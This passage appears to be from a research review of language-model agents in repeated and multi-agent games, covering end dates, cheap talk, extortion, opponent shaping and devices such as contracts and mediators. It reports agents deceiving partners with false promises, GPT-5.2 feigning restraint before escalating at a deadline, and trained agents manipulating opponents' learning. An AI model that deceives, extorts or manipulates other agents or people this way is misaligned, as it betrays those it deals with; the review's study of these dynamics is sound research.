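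That conclusion doesn't follow from the prompt alone, because the prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numbers and didn't say whether payoffs add up over time. Suppose they do, and attacking alone is worth 5, mutual restraint 4 and mutual attack 2. In the ninth period, an agent that expects both sides to attack in the tenth gets 4 + 2 = 6 by waiting, if its partner also waits, and 5 by attacking. Peace until the last period is therefore an equilibrium. With the parts-swap numbers, waiting gives 3 + 1 = 4 and attacking gives 5, so peace breaks down before the last period. The models may have applied the textbook result for repeated dilemmas without checking that it fitted this game.

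*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives more direct evidence of recall. A level-k player reasons a fixed number of steps about others. Teo had Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, play a ten-round, four-player game. Each player received 20 tokens a round and could put them into a common pool. Every token in the pool returned 0.4 tokens to each player, so each token a player contributed left that player 0.6 tokens worse off.

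The 32-billion-parameter model with instruction training contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens a round when the rules gave a continuation probability than when they gave a known end. The smaller models, and versions without instruction training, contributed about the same either way. Even when the prompt identified the last round, the largest model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. Human contributions in the comparison data fell by 0.91 tokens a round. Teo concludes that the large model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation and didn't reason backward from the last round.

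This fits the jump in cooperation that Zheng and colleagues found when the rules merely mentioned continuation. We can infer less from it about current models, because Qwen 2.5 is old and Gemini 3 Pro clearly responded to the tenth round in Affonso's games. But defecting only in the last round doesn't require backward induction either, since an agent only needs to notice that no round follows. A company's agent that recalls a rule about endings may respond more to the wording of a notice than to how much business the company still stands to lose.

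### Good behaviour before a deadline

A deadline can also make an agent's past behavior misleading. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Twelve crises had a stated time limit, and the other nine had no explicit deadline but ended after at most 40 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then privately chose an action, from surrender to full nuclear war.

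GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but it won six of eight when there was one. Its median peak on the simulation's escalation scale rose from 175, a level of nuclear posturing, to 900, above the threshold for threatening strategic strikes. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the final turn, and a simulated accident escalated this to all-out war. Gemini had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold because it had tended to act less aggressively than it announced.

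GPT-5.2 may not have planned this deception from the start, but its earlier restraint was poor evidence of what it would do at the deadline. The comparison is limited because there were few games and only some scenarios had deadlines, so the games differed in story as well as time limit. Each crisis also had a winner, so it was closer to a zero-sum contest than to a trading relationship. Half the deadline games ended well before the limit, so a known end didn't always make agents wait for the last turn.

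### When uncertainty protects and when it exposes

Uncertainty about the end protects cooperation when both agents share it and each expects to lose more from retaliation than it could gain by shading. The size of each deal matters as much as the length of the relationship. If one order is *k* times the usual size, B's agent gains 2*k* points by shading on it, but retaliation still loses it only 2 points in each later swap. It therefore has reason to honour the order only if it expects at least *k* more ordinary swaps. With a continuation probability of 0.9 it expects nine, so it would honour an order eight times the usual size but shade on one ten times as large as usual.

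Whether B cooperates depends on its estimate of the future, which A's agent may not know. A long history of honest small orders doesn't reveal that estimate, because a B that knows the end date behaves perfectly until its last swap. In the worked example, A lost only 3 points on that swap because all the orders were the same size. If B can choose the size of the final order, A's loss could exceed everything it gained from the relationship. None of the experiments above gave one language-model agent the end date while hiding it from another, so it is unknown how often agents would exploit such a secret.

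An agent that can leave at will can cheat without waiting for a final date. If B's company can cheat, close its account and return under another name, A has nobody to retaliate against. A also can't retaliate if its harness loses the record of earlier swaps. In both cases, the probability to compare with one half is the chance that A will deal with B again and recognise it, which may be close to zero even if the marketplace stays open for years.

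Announcing the end to everybody removes B's secret but may also destroy the cooperation that survived while B kept it. In theory, A's total in the example would fall from 33 to 12. Affonso's results suggest the loss is smaller when agents can retaliate, since many models kept cooperating until near the end. Chupilkin's results suggest that agents may stop cooperating altogether when a single betrayal ends the game.

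## Do messages between agents inform or manipulate?

An operator that announces an end date has little reason to lie about it, but the agents may have a reason to. A supplier that expects to trade for years will tell A's agent so, but a supplier that plans to cheat on one large order and disappear will send the same message, so A's agent learns nothing from it. B's agent will usually be honest about a delivery address, because both companies lose if the parts go to the wrong place. How much cheap talk can convey depends on how far the two sides' interests agree, and game theorists can calculate it exactly for simple cases.

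### What a biased adviser can credibly say

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender that knows a fact and a receiver that has to act on it. Suppose B has sold A a machine, and only B's agent knows how many spare parts the machine will need. A's agent thinks every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A wants to order as many as the machine needs, while B would like A to order 10 more. Each side loses the square of the difference between the order and the number it wants, and both agents know about this conflict.

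Reporting the exact number honestly is not an equilibrium here. If A's agent believed every figure, B's agent would add 10 to each one, and A's agent would then have no reason to believe them. But B's agent can credibly say whether the number is low or high, as long as the dividing line is 30. A's agent orders 15, the average of the numbers from 0 to 30, if it hears "low", and 65 if it hears "high". If the machine needs exactly 30 parts, B's ideal order is 40, which is 25 away from both 15 and 65, so both words are equally good for B's agent. It prefers an order of 15 when the number is below 30 and 65 when it is above, so it never gains by using the wrong word.

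According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender with a bias of β on a scale from 0 to 1 generally needs a dividing line at 1/2 − 2β. Once the bias reaches 1/4, no dividing line works, and only "babbling" equilibria remain, in which the receiver ignores the sender's messages.

A less biased sender can use more messages. At every dividing line, the sender must be indifferent between the messages on either side, so each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 10, each range must be 40 wider than the last, so two ranges, of widths 30 and 70, fit between 0 and 100, but three do not. The table applies the same rule to other biases. A's typical error is the square root of its average squared error.

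| Extra parts B wants A to order | Most messages with different meanings | A's typical error, in parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 12.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 17.6 |
| 25 or more | 1 | 28.9 |

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium reveals only which range the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem. Babbling, in which messages carry no information, is an equilibrium at every level of bias, so even agents with identical interests may fail to communicate.

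B's bias also hurts B, which would be better off if it were unable to lie. If B's agent could only tell the truth, A would always order 10 fewer parts than B's ideal, and B's loss would be 100. With two messages and a bias of 10, B's average loss is about 408.

### Rational and credulous listeners

In this equilibrium, A's agent orders 65 parts when it hears "high", even if the machine needs only 31. The machine is equally likely to need 99, so the errors average out to zero over many machines. B's agent can't shift that average by saying "high" more often, because a listener that understands how B's agent uses the word would lower its order to match. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) concludes that the sender's incentive to deceive a rational listener is self-defeating.

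That protection depends on A's agent knowing B's bias, which it may not know if B's goals are hidden. If A's agent wrongly thinks B has no bias, B's agent can add 10 to every figure, and A will order 10 parts too many every time.

Kartik and colleagues study what happens when some listeners take messages literally. Their result requires that there be no upper limit on the number of parts a machine might need. Suppose a fifth of B's customers are credulous, and B wants its customers' average order to be 10 above what they need. B's agent then adds 50 to every figure. Credulous customers order 50 too many, while the others subtract 50 and order exactly what they need, so the average order is 10 above the true need, as B wanted. Exaggerating more would make both groups order more and push the average past B's ideal, so B's agent has no reason to change.

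The exaggeration equals the bias divided by the credulous share. If only one customer in twenty is credulous, B's agent adds 200, so in this model credulous customers do worse the rarer they are. Their presence helps the other customers, who now learn the exact number instead of a range. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) found the same combination of inflated language, biased decisions and more precise information when the two sides' interests partly agree.

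Legal penalties or moral constraints on lying have a similar effect in Kartik and colleagues' model. The sender exaggerates until the drawbacks of lying further would match the benefits, and a listener that knows this can infer the truth. Training that makes a model reluctant to state falsehoods might act as a similar constraint, though a buyer would need to know how reluctant the model was.

Language-model agents are sometimes rational and sometimes credulous. The haggling agents described earlier half believed their partners' misleading claims and still got the better deal, while Claude Opus 4.8 paid fraudulent suppliers thousands of dollars. A seller's agent that doesn't know whether a buyer is rational or credulous is in roughly the same position as Kartik and colleagues' sender.

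### Promises from agents with hidden personas

Crawford and Sobel's sender reports a fact, but agents in a repeated deal mostly make promises about what they will do. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested such promises with the parts-swap payoffs. Each agent had one of three personas, which its partner could not see. Neutral agents tried to earn as much as they could. The prompt told benevolent agents to value their partner's payoff as much as their own and not to deceive, but to defend themselves against exploitation. It told deceptive agents to put their own payoff first, and it allowed them to consider misleading their partner if that served them, but did not order them to.

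Every game lasted 30 rounds. The agents didn't know this, and their prompt stated a 70 per cent chance of another round after each one. The software reversed 10 per cent of all actions at random, so an agent that meant to honour a deal sometimes shaded, and its partner couldn't tell an accident from a choice. Every pairing of personas played 15 games with messages and 15 without. In the games with messages, each agent wrote one sentence after choosing its action, and its partner read it before the next round. All the agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model from Google.

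| Persona | Promises to cooperate that it broke | Information its messages gave about its next action |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 0% | 0.50 bits |
| Neutral | 1.1% | 0.49 bits |
| Deceptive | 84% | 0.02 bits |

One bit is the information in a fair coin toss, enough to settle a choice between two equally likely actions. The deceptive agents' messages carried almost no information about what they would do, because the messages hardly varied. The agents promised cooperation in 89 per cent of the rounds in which they defected and 75 per cent of those in which they cooperated. An agent that always announced the opposite of its plan would have deceived its partner less effectively, since the partner could have learned to reverse every message.

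Honest messages helped most after cooperation had broken down. Neutral agents returned to cooperation after mutual defection 22 per cent of the time with messages, compared with 9 per cent without. In one game without messages, two neutral agents cooperated until one defected in round 6 to test the other. They then kept retaliating, one returning to cooperation just as the other punished it, and by round 20 both had given up on cooperating. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

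Deceivers did badly in these games. The table shows the average payoff per round of the agent on the left when messages were allowed.

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

A deceptive agent outscored its neutral partner, 1.69 to 1.55, but two neutral agents scored 2.33 each. Deceptive agents are also easy to detect. Because of the accidental reversals, a neutral agent would seem to break about 11 per cent of its promises and a deceptive one about 77 per cent. An agent that initially thought its partner was equally likely to be neutral or deceptive would be 88 per cent sure it was deceptive after one broken promise and 98 per cent sure after two.

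Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the payoffs to calculate how a population would change if personas that earned more than average became more common. They repeated the calculation 2,000 times with resampled games. With messages, the deceptive personas died out, and a wholly benevolent population was stable in 70 per cent of the repetitions. Without messages, a wholly neutral population was stable in 86 per cent and a wholly deceptive one in 26 per cent (both can be stable in the same repetition).

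However, driving out deceivers did not lead to the highest payoffs. Among themselves, benevolent agents earned 1.90 and neutral agents earned 2.33. Benevolent agents took over in the calculation because they did slightly better than neutral agents against each kind of partner, by as little as 0.01 points a round. With 15 games per pairing, a margin that small could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also looked for signs of deception inside the model. A classifier that used the wording of the deceptive agents' written reasoning did no better than chance at predicting whether they would keep a promise. A classifier that used the model's activations separated the two cases perfectly. But the activations were recorded as the model output its choice, so the classifier may have detected the chosen action rather than a plan to deceive. It also had only 25 examples in which a deceptive agent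 meant to keep its promise and an accident intervened.

### Why the same lies paid in a shared pool

The deceptive persona did much better in a four-player game. In each round, every agent either harvested apples or cleaned up waste. Harvesters shared that round's apples equally, and cleaners got none. Waste grew by 8 units a round and each cleaner removed 4, so two cleaners could keep it steady. If too much waste built up, the crop shrank.

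The table shows average payoffs per round when one agent joined three of another kind.

| Group | Newcomer, silent | Newcomer, with messages | Each of the others, silent | Each of the others, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| 1 neutral, 3 benevolent | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 |

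Messages increased the deceiver's lead over each benevolent agent from 1.62 to 5.75 points a round. Deceptive agents pledged to clean in 43 per cent of the rounds in which they harvested, and the others responded by cleaning in 71 to 78 per cent of rounds, up from 62 to 63 per cent without messages. When the others were benevolent, their extra cleaning raised the group's total from 10.18 to 11.27, but the deceiver's score rose by more than that.

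The main difference from the two-player game is that a cooperator cannot withhold benefits from one particular partner. If B's agent keeps breaking its promises in the parts swap, A's agent can shade in return, and only B suffers. But when a benevolent agent stops cleaning, the crop shrinks for the whole group, including the agents that kept their word. The prompt showed every agent what each of the others had done, so the agents did not lack the information to single out a promise-breaker.

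The three honest agents could have limited the deceiver's share by taking turns to harvest, since two cleaners were enough. A deceiver that always harvested would then have taken about half the apples. Among benevolent agents, the deceiver actually took 63 per cent.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues say that communication amplifies an agent's existing disposition. The last row of the table doesn't fit this very well, because messages protected the group from a newcomer that was merely selfish. This neutral agent earned more than twice as much as its benevolent partners when no agents could communicate, but less than they did when all of them could.

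The explanation based on withholding benefits is persuasive, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the two games also differed in the number of players, in whether messages were private or public, and in what the prompt said about the game's length. All the results come from one fairly small model with assigned personas. The mixed-model groups described earlier suggest that other models could treat the same promises quite differently.

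### Steadier play is not always better play

Messages can also change behaviour without conveying much. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) measured how often agents changed their action from one round to the next. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played four two-action games, each presented through six stories, such as business or international relations. In half of the 19,200 ten-round games, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before each action. The agents didn't know how many rounds they would play. On average, they switched actions 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them.

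An agent that rarely switches is easier to predict, but it may consistently choose badly. Two agents that shade in every parts swap never switch and earn 1 each, while two that honour and shade together in alternate months switch every time and average 2. The researchers' measure would rate the first pair as perfectly stable and the second as completely unstable.

In this experiment, steadier play came with more mutual cooperation in all four games, and average payoffs rose by between 0.40 and 1.04 points a round. But Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B account for most of the drop in switching. Without messages, both switched more than 90 per cent of the time, whereas an agent that chose at random each round would switch at most half the time. They did this even in a game where one action is better whatever the other player does. In that game, both Qwen agents alternated throughout in 591 of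 600 pairs without messages. Messages cut switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma 2 9B and 8 for Falcon 3 7B. Messages made agents switch significantly more in five of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and all five used social or team stories.

Messages may therefore have helped mainly by breaking a habit of switching answers. To find out whether the content mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed saved games with different text in place of the latest message. For Falcon, irrelevant text reduced expected switching by 4.8 points and real messages by 4.4. For Qwen, irrelevant text reduced it by 7.4 points and real messages by 12.9. Qwen also switched more when the irrelevant text appeared as its partner's words, so it did respond to what its partner seemed to be saying. A designer who sees fewer switches after letting agents exchange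 messages can't assume that the agents are informing each other.

### Extortion without words

An agent can also manipulate its partner through its moves alone. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can enforce an unfair division of the gains, whatever the other does.

In the parts swap, each company gets 1 if both always shade, so a company's gain is whatever it gets above 1. To make its average gain three times B's, A's agent needs to remember only the last swap. It honours the next one with the probability in the final column.

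| Last swap | A's gain | B's gain | A's gain minus three times B's | Chance that A honours next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honoured | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| Only A honoured | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Only B honoured | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 27% |
| Both shaded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Each probability starts from what A just did, counted as 1 for honouring and 0 for shading, and adds the number in the fourth column divided by 26. Over a long relationship these additions must average zero, because A's rate of honouring can't rise or fall for ever. The fourth column must then average zero too, which means that A's average gain is exactly three times B's. B's choices affect how often each row occurs, but they can't change this ratio. (The divisor only has to be large enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1.)

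If B always honours, A honours 7 swaps in every 11. A then averages 3.73 and B averages 1.91, compared with 3 each when both always honour. If B always shades, both average 1. B earns most by always honouring, although A takes three quarters of the combined gain above 1 each. Press and Dyson point out that an agent that adjusts its play to raise its own payoff will learn to give in.

If B's agent recognizes the extortion, it can refuse to cooperate. It then loses 0.91 per swap while A's agent loses 2.73, so A's agent may change its strategy first if it can adapt. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) examines such "unbending" strategies. Extortion also fails when both agents use it, because if each insists on three times the other's gain, both gains must be zero.

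People often give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports experiments in which people played against computer programs. An extortionate program earned more than a generous one when the game was long enough and the players knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

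The argument depends on long-run averages, so little follows from it about a relationship of five swaps. In a long relationship, though, B's agent might not notice the extortion. It would see a partner that honours about 64 per cent of its deals and returns to cooperation fairly often, and it could mistake the bad shipments for carelessness, especially if A's agent apologised after each one.

### Training an agent to shape its opponent

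Extortion relies on the opponent adapting in its own interest. Opponent shaping goes further by training one agent to influence how another learns. LOLA, the learning algorithm mentioned earlier, is one such method. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the idea to language models.

Two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, trained against each other in games of 20 rounds. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated its weights after each game to earn more in games like the one it had just played. The other, the shaper, updated only after a series of five games, and its reward was its total over the series. It therefore got credit for later earnings if an early move made its opponent learn something useful to it. The shaper also saw a running count of past outcomes.

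Their prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the parts swap, except that defecting against a cooperator paid 4 instead of 5. When two ordinary learners played each other, both ended up defecting and earned 1.00 each a round. A shaper earned 3.96 a round, while its opponent earned 0.10. The opponent had learned to cooperate almost every time even though the shaper almost always defected, and it could have guaranteed itself 1 a round by defecting.

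The shaper reached this point gradually. It cooperated often at the start of training, cut back sharply, held its cooperation steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly reduced it again. By the end, the opponent had probably almost stopped defecting, so it had few chances to discover that defecting brought higher rewards. This explanation is a guess, but the result held across five random seeds and with opponents that began training at different levels of cooperation. Giving an ordinary learner extra information about past rounds did not produce the same effect.

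The shaper also won at matching pennies, earning 0.99 a round while its opponent lost the same amount. An agent that keeps learning from a skilled opponent can therefore do much worse than one that always plays the 50:50 mixture.

The same method can benefit both sides. In a stag hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting the stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone, ordinary learners had an average payoff of 1.30 each. With a shaper, both averaged 3.96. In a prisoner's dilemma modified to give the shaper extra reward for mutual cooperation, the opponent's payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.86. Because the opponent gained in both games, this shaping was not manipulation.

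These agents sent no messages and chose each action with a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. The opponent also retrained between games, which a deployed purchasing agent would not normally do partway through a trading relationship. The danger is greater for a developer that later trains its model on records of past deals, because a trading partner could have chosen its behaviour to influence that training. It is not known whether larger models are easier or harder to shape.

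### Would silence be safer?

Some evidence supports communication as a remedy. When agents could talk, neutral agents forgave each other more often, and war became less common in Chupilkin's security game. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, found a more limited benefit in a game where agents competed for shared resources. Letting agents declare future attacks reduced the risk of extinction but not the amount of fighting. Some agents lied about their plans without permission, and explicit permission to lie mainly increased bluffing and diversion rather than direct betrayal.

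Those who see communication as the main weakness can cite the shared pool and the promises that Shi and colleagues' agents planned to break before making them. They can also cite *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), in which 150 agents navigated a simplified New York while 100 others, whose identities were hidden, tried to talk them into passing billboards. The travellers rejected more than 90 per cent of the harmful suggestions at the time, but even in the best of ten rounds of training, 70.7 per cent of them visited a billboard location at some point.

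Refusing bad advice on the spot was not enough to keep these agents away from the billboards, but the 70.7 per cent figure includes every visit, whatever the cause, and some may have been ordinary detours. Three language models that judged the travellers' routes also had difficulty recognising manipulation. Their agreement on how susceptible an agent had been was only 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.65 on how directly it had pursued its goal.

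Banning messages between agents would stop false promises and make prompt injection harder, but much manipulation would remain. The deceiver in the shared pool earned more than its benevolent partners even when agents couldn't send messages, the shaper took almost everything without sending any, and an agent can extort another with only a record of their last swap. A ban would also remove the messages that let honest agents recover from accidents. For two companies that trade repeatedly and can each retaliate, the evidence favours letting the agents talk. It favours more caution in a group that shares a resource, because catching a liar doesn't let the others exclude it.

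Even the favourable evidence comes from clumsy deceivers. Tirapongprasert and colleagues' deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises, so a partner needed only a round or two to detect them. If a supplier waited for a large order before cheating, its messages would match its actions until then. It would look honest on the researchers' measures, and A's agent would have learned to forgive it.

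## The case for changing the rules of interaction

If a buyer pays only after an independent inspector has passed the parts, even a supplier that has been waiting for a large order to cheat on can't do so, and the buyer doesn't have to work out what the supplier wants. Some researchers conclude from cases like this that if nobody can predict how agents will play when their goals, beliefs and horizon are hidden, designers should change the setting so that less depends on those things.

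The idea of changing the rules comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested players reach a good joint result. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) made it part of a wider research programme and listed commitments and institutions, alongside understanding and communication, as what agents need to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) treated the problem as a safety issue, because capable agents with different owners can come into conflict, fail to coordinate, or collude against everybody else. By 2026, researchers were testing particular rules on language models.

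### Four devices for the parts swap

A marketplace can publish how each company behaved in its earlier swaps. If A shades against B, A's next partner can see that and shade in return, even if A never meets B again. Reputation removes the need to know how long any one relationship will last, and it gives strangers some evidence about A's goals. But it deters A only if A expects enough further trade with somebody and its future partners read the record. Suppose companies honour deals unless they have seen a bad record, and only half of them look. Once it has a bad record, a company that always shades gets 5 from one half and 1 from the other, an average of 3, which is what an honest company earns. It also gets 5 from its first partner, before it has a bad record, so on average it earns more in total than an honest company however long the market lasts.

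Records are also easy to misread. If C shaded only because its partner was a known cheat, C's record still shows a bad deal. A reader has to check the partner's record too, and perhaps those of the partner's other partners.

A mediator, as Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied it in 2009, is a service that makes moves for companies that delegate to it, following a rule published in advance. Here, the mediator could honour for both companies if both delegate, and shade for a company that delegates alone.

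| | B delegates | B shades | B honours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **A shades** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| **A honours** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

Whatever B does, A gets at least as much by delegating as by moving for itself. A therefore doesn't need to estimate B's goals or beliefs, and the device works even in a single swap. But A must know its own payoffs and trust that the mediator controls the shipments and will follow the published rule. Mutual shading also remains an equilibrium, because a company whose partner shades gets 1 whether it delegates or shades.

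A contract can attach payments to moves. Suppose a company that shades while its partner honours must pay that partner 3. If B honours, A now gets 3 by honouring and 5 − 3 = 2 by shading. If B shades, A gets 0 + 3 = 3 by honouring and 1 by shading. Honouring is now the dominant move, so once both companies have signed, neither needs to know the other's beliefs or the horizon. Any payment above 2 would work, because a company gains 2 by cheating an honest partner. Whoever drafts the contract therefore needs to know something about the companies' hidden payoffs. Somebody also has to establish who shaded. If inspections catch only half of the bad shipments, the payment has to exceed 4.

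Finally, each company can hand its decision to a short program that the other company's program can read. A's program might honour if B's program is identical to it, and shade otherwise. If B submits the same program, both honour. If B changes its program to shade, the texts no longer match, so A's program shades too and B gets 1 instead of 3. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium in 2004. A's program can read B's code instead of relying on a guess about what B will do, so A doesn't need to know B's goals or whether they will meet again. It does need to know that B will run the code it showed. Requiring identical text is also brittle, since one stray space would end the cooperation. Researchers have instead designed programs that cooperate when they can prove something about the other program's behaviour.

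### How six models used the devices

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. It proves that each can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game, though the first two require a high enough probability that play continues. The proof for reputation uses records that reach back to a partner's earlier partners. The theorem gives the same guarantee for all four devices, and universal defection remains an equilibrium, so the theorem can't predict which device will work best in practice.

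The researchers used four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a game in which an investor had to rely on a partner to share the returns, and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a sum from $2 to $5. Both received the lower sum, and if the sums differed, the player who had named the higher one then paid the other $2, which tempts each to undercut. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers prompted them to maximise their own points.

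In repeated games, each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, and agents saw what had happened in the last three rounds. The agents wrote the proposals for mediators and contracts themselves and chose one by vote. The experiment produced more than 50,000 decisions. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more than average became more common.

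| Device | Average score with all models equally common | Average score after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing the partner's own record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, adding the records of its past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a device, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost all the time. Repetition with a fixed partner helped a lot, but much of the benefit disappeared when partners changed every round, even though agents could see their new partners' past behavior. The agents seem to have used these records badly. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. Adding the records of past partners, which should in theory help agents tell punishment from cheating, made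 the results worse. Agents also cooperated more under reputation when the game was less likely to continue, the opposite of what the incentives imply.

Each combination of models ran only three times per game. The error ranges for repetition and mediators overlap, so their ranking is uncertain, but the gap between contracts and reputation is large.

Contracts did well partly because a group needs only one good draft. In the public-goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. In the investment game, which was harder, most models' drafts succeeded only 50 to 67 per cent of the time. Mediators did slightly worse than contracts overall because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable", much like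 the agents that ignored their own beliefs.

A contract can also secure cooperation while dividing the gains very unevenly. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned from plain cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice in this setting.

The last column of the table is the best argument for these devices. In the diner's dilemma described earlier, companies that each chose the most profitable model would have dropped the cooperative one, and all would have ended up poorer. Under repetition, mediators and contracts, the same way of choosing models raised scores almost to the maximum.

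### Telling agents that a mediator exists

An easier option is to leave the software unchanged and describe an institution in the prompt. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,535 invented scenarios, derived from a catalogue of AI risks and built around six standard two-player games. In one, a defence minister and a rival each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Across 15 models, each playing both sides, the agents reached the outcome with the highest total payoff 61 per cent of the time overall and 47 per cent in the prisoner's dilemmas.

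For six of the models, the researchers then added text describing non-binding messages, a binding contract, a contract with penalties, side payments or a trusted mediator. All five raised the average rate of best outcomes above the baseline of 0.62. The binding contract added only 0.03, and the mediator added 0.31.

The mediator in these prompts only recommends an action to each side, which solves some problems much better than others. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, give an example in which two companies need to choose the same communication format for their agents, but each prefers a different one. If the formats match, the company that prefers the chosen format gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they don't match, each loses 2. When a mediator picks a format by coin toss and recommends it to both, neither company gains by disobeying, and each has an expected payoff of 4. The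 recommendation works because it gives each company a reliable belief about what the other will do, which it lacked before.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a recommendation to cooperate doesn't remove the incentive to defect. Prisoner's dilemmas made up about a third of the scenarios, so a rate of 0.93 means that the models cooperated in more than three quarters of them, even if every failure was in a prisoner's dilemma. They followed the recommendation although ignoring it would have given them a higher payoff. That is encouraging about these models, but an agent whose owner tells it to put profit first may not follow such recommendations as often.

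In the game of Chicken, each side wants the other to give way, and both suffer badly if neither does. The contract and message prompts made crashes more common, raising the rate from 6 per cent to 38 per cent with contracts and to 26 per cent with messages. Models often drove straight on when told that the other side would swerve. Removing uncertainty about the other side's move made conflict more likely because the risk of a crash had been restraining both sides.

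### Programs that models write and read

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can read a strategy from its code. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the programs' names and comments hidden, and 84 per cent with every variable name scrambled as well, so a misleading label would not have fooled it often. Programs that chose partly at random were harder to classify.

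The researchers then had copies of Kimi K2, an open model, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. Each program received its opponent's code when it ran. After every ten-round game, the agents could read the last program they had faced and write a new one.

Only the deceptive agents regularly wrote code meant to mislead, but they did not earn much more than their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, which used the parts-swap payoffs, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players on a grid could harm each other by collecting the wrong coins, agents that simply maximised their payoff took over the population.

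It isn't clear how much of the cooperation came from readable code. The programs inspected each other most in the first game and then relied increasingly on the history of play, often using versions of tit-for-tat. Because each game lasted ten rounds, ordinary retaliation could have produced much of the cooperation. A single-round test would separate the two explanations.

Purchasing agents face a further problem. If B's program passes the decision to a language model, A can read every line of the program and still not know what B will do. The device suits decisions that a company can express as ordinary code, such as shipping top-grade parts whenever an inspector has certified the partner's last shipment.

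### What a marketplace should tell its agents

A marketplace's rules also determine what each agent learns about the others. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, November 2026) varied how much information agents received, testing ten models with the markets and instructions fixed. With the least information, an agent knew its own values but not the other side's. With coarse information, it also had a rough indication, such as how the other side ranked the goods or whether a worthwhile deal existed. With full information, it saw the other side's exact values or costs.

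The researchers used three settings. In the first, two agents swapped resources. In the second, a buyer and a seller haggled over one item. In the third, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price to an auction, which paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded only if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. The table shows the share of the possible gains that agents achieved when they dealt with copies of the same model.

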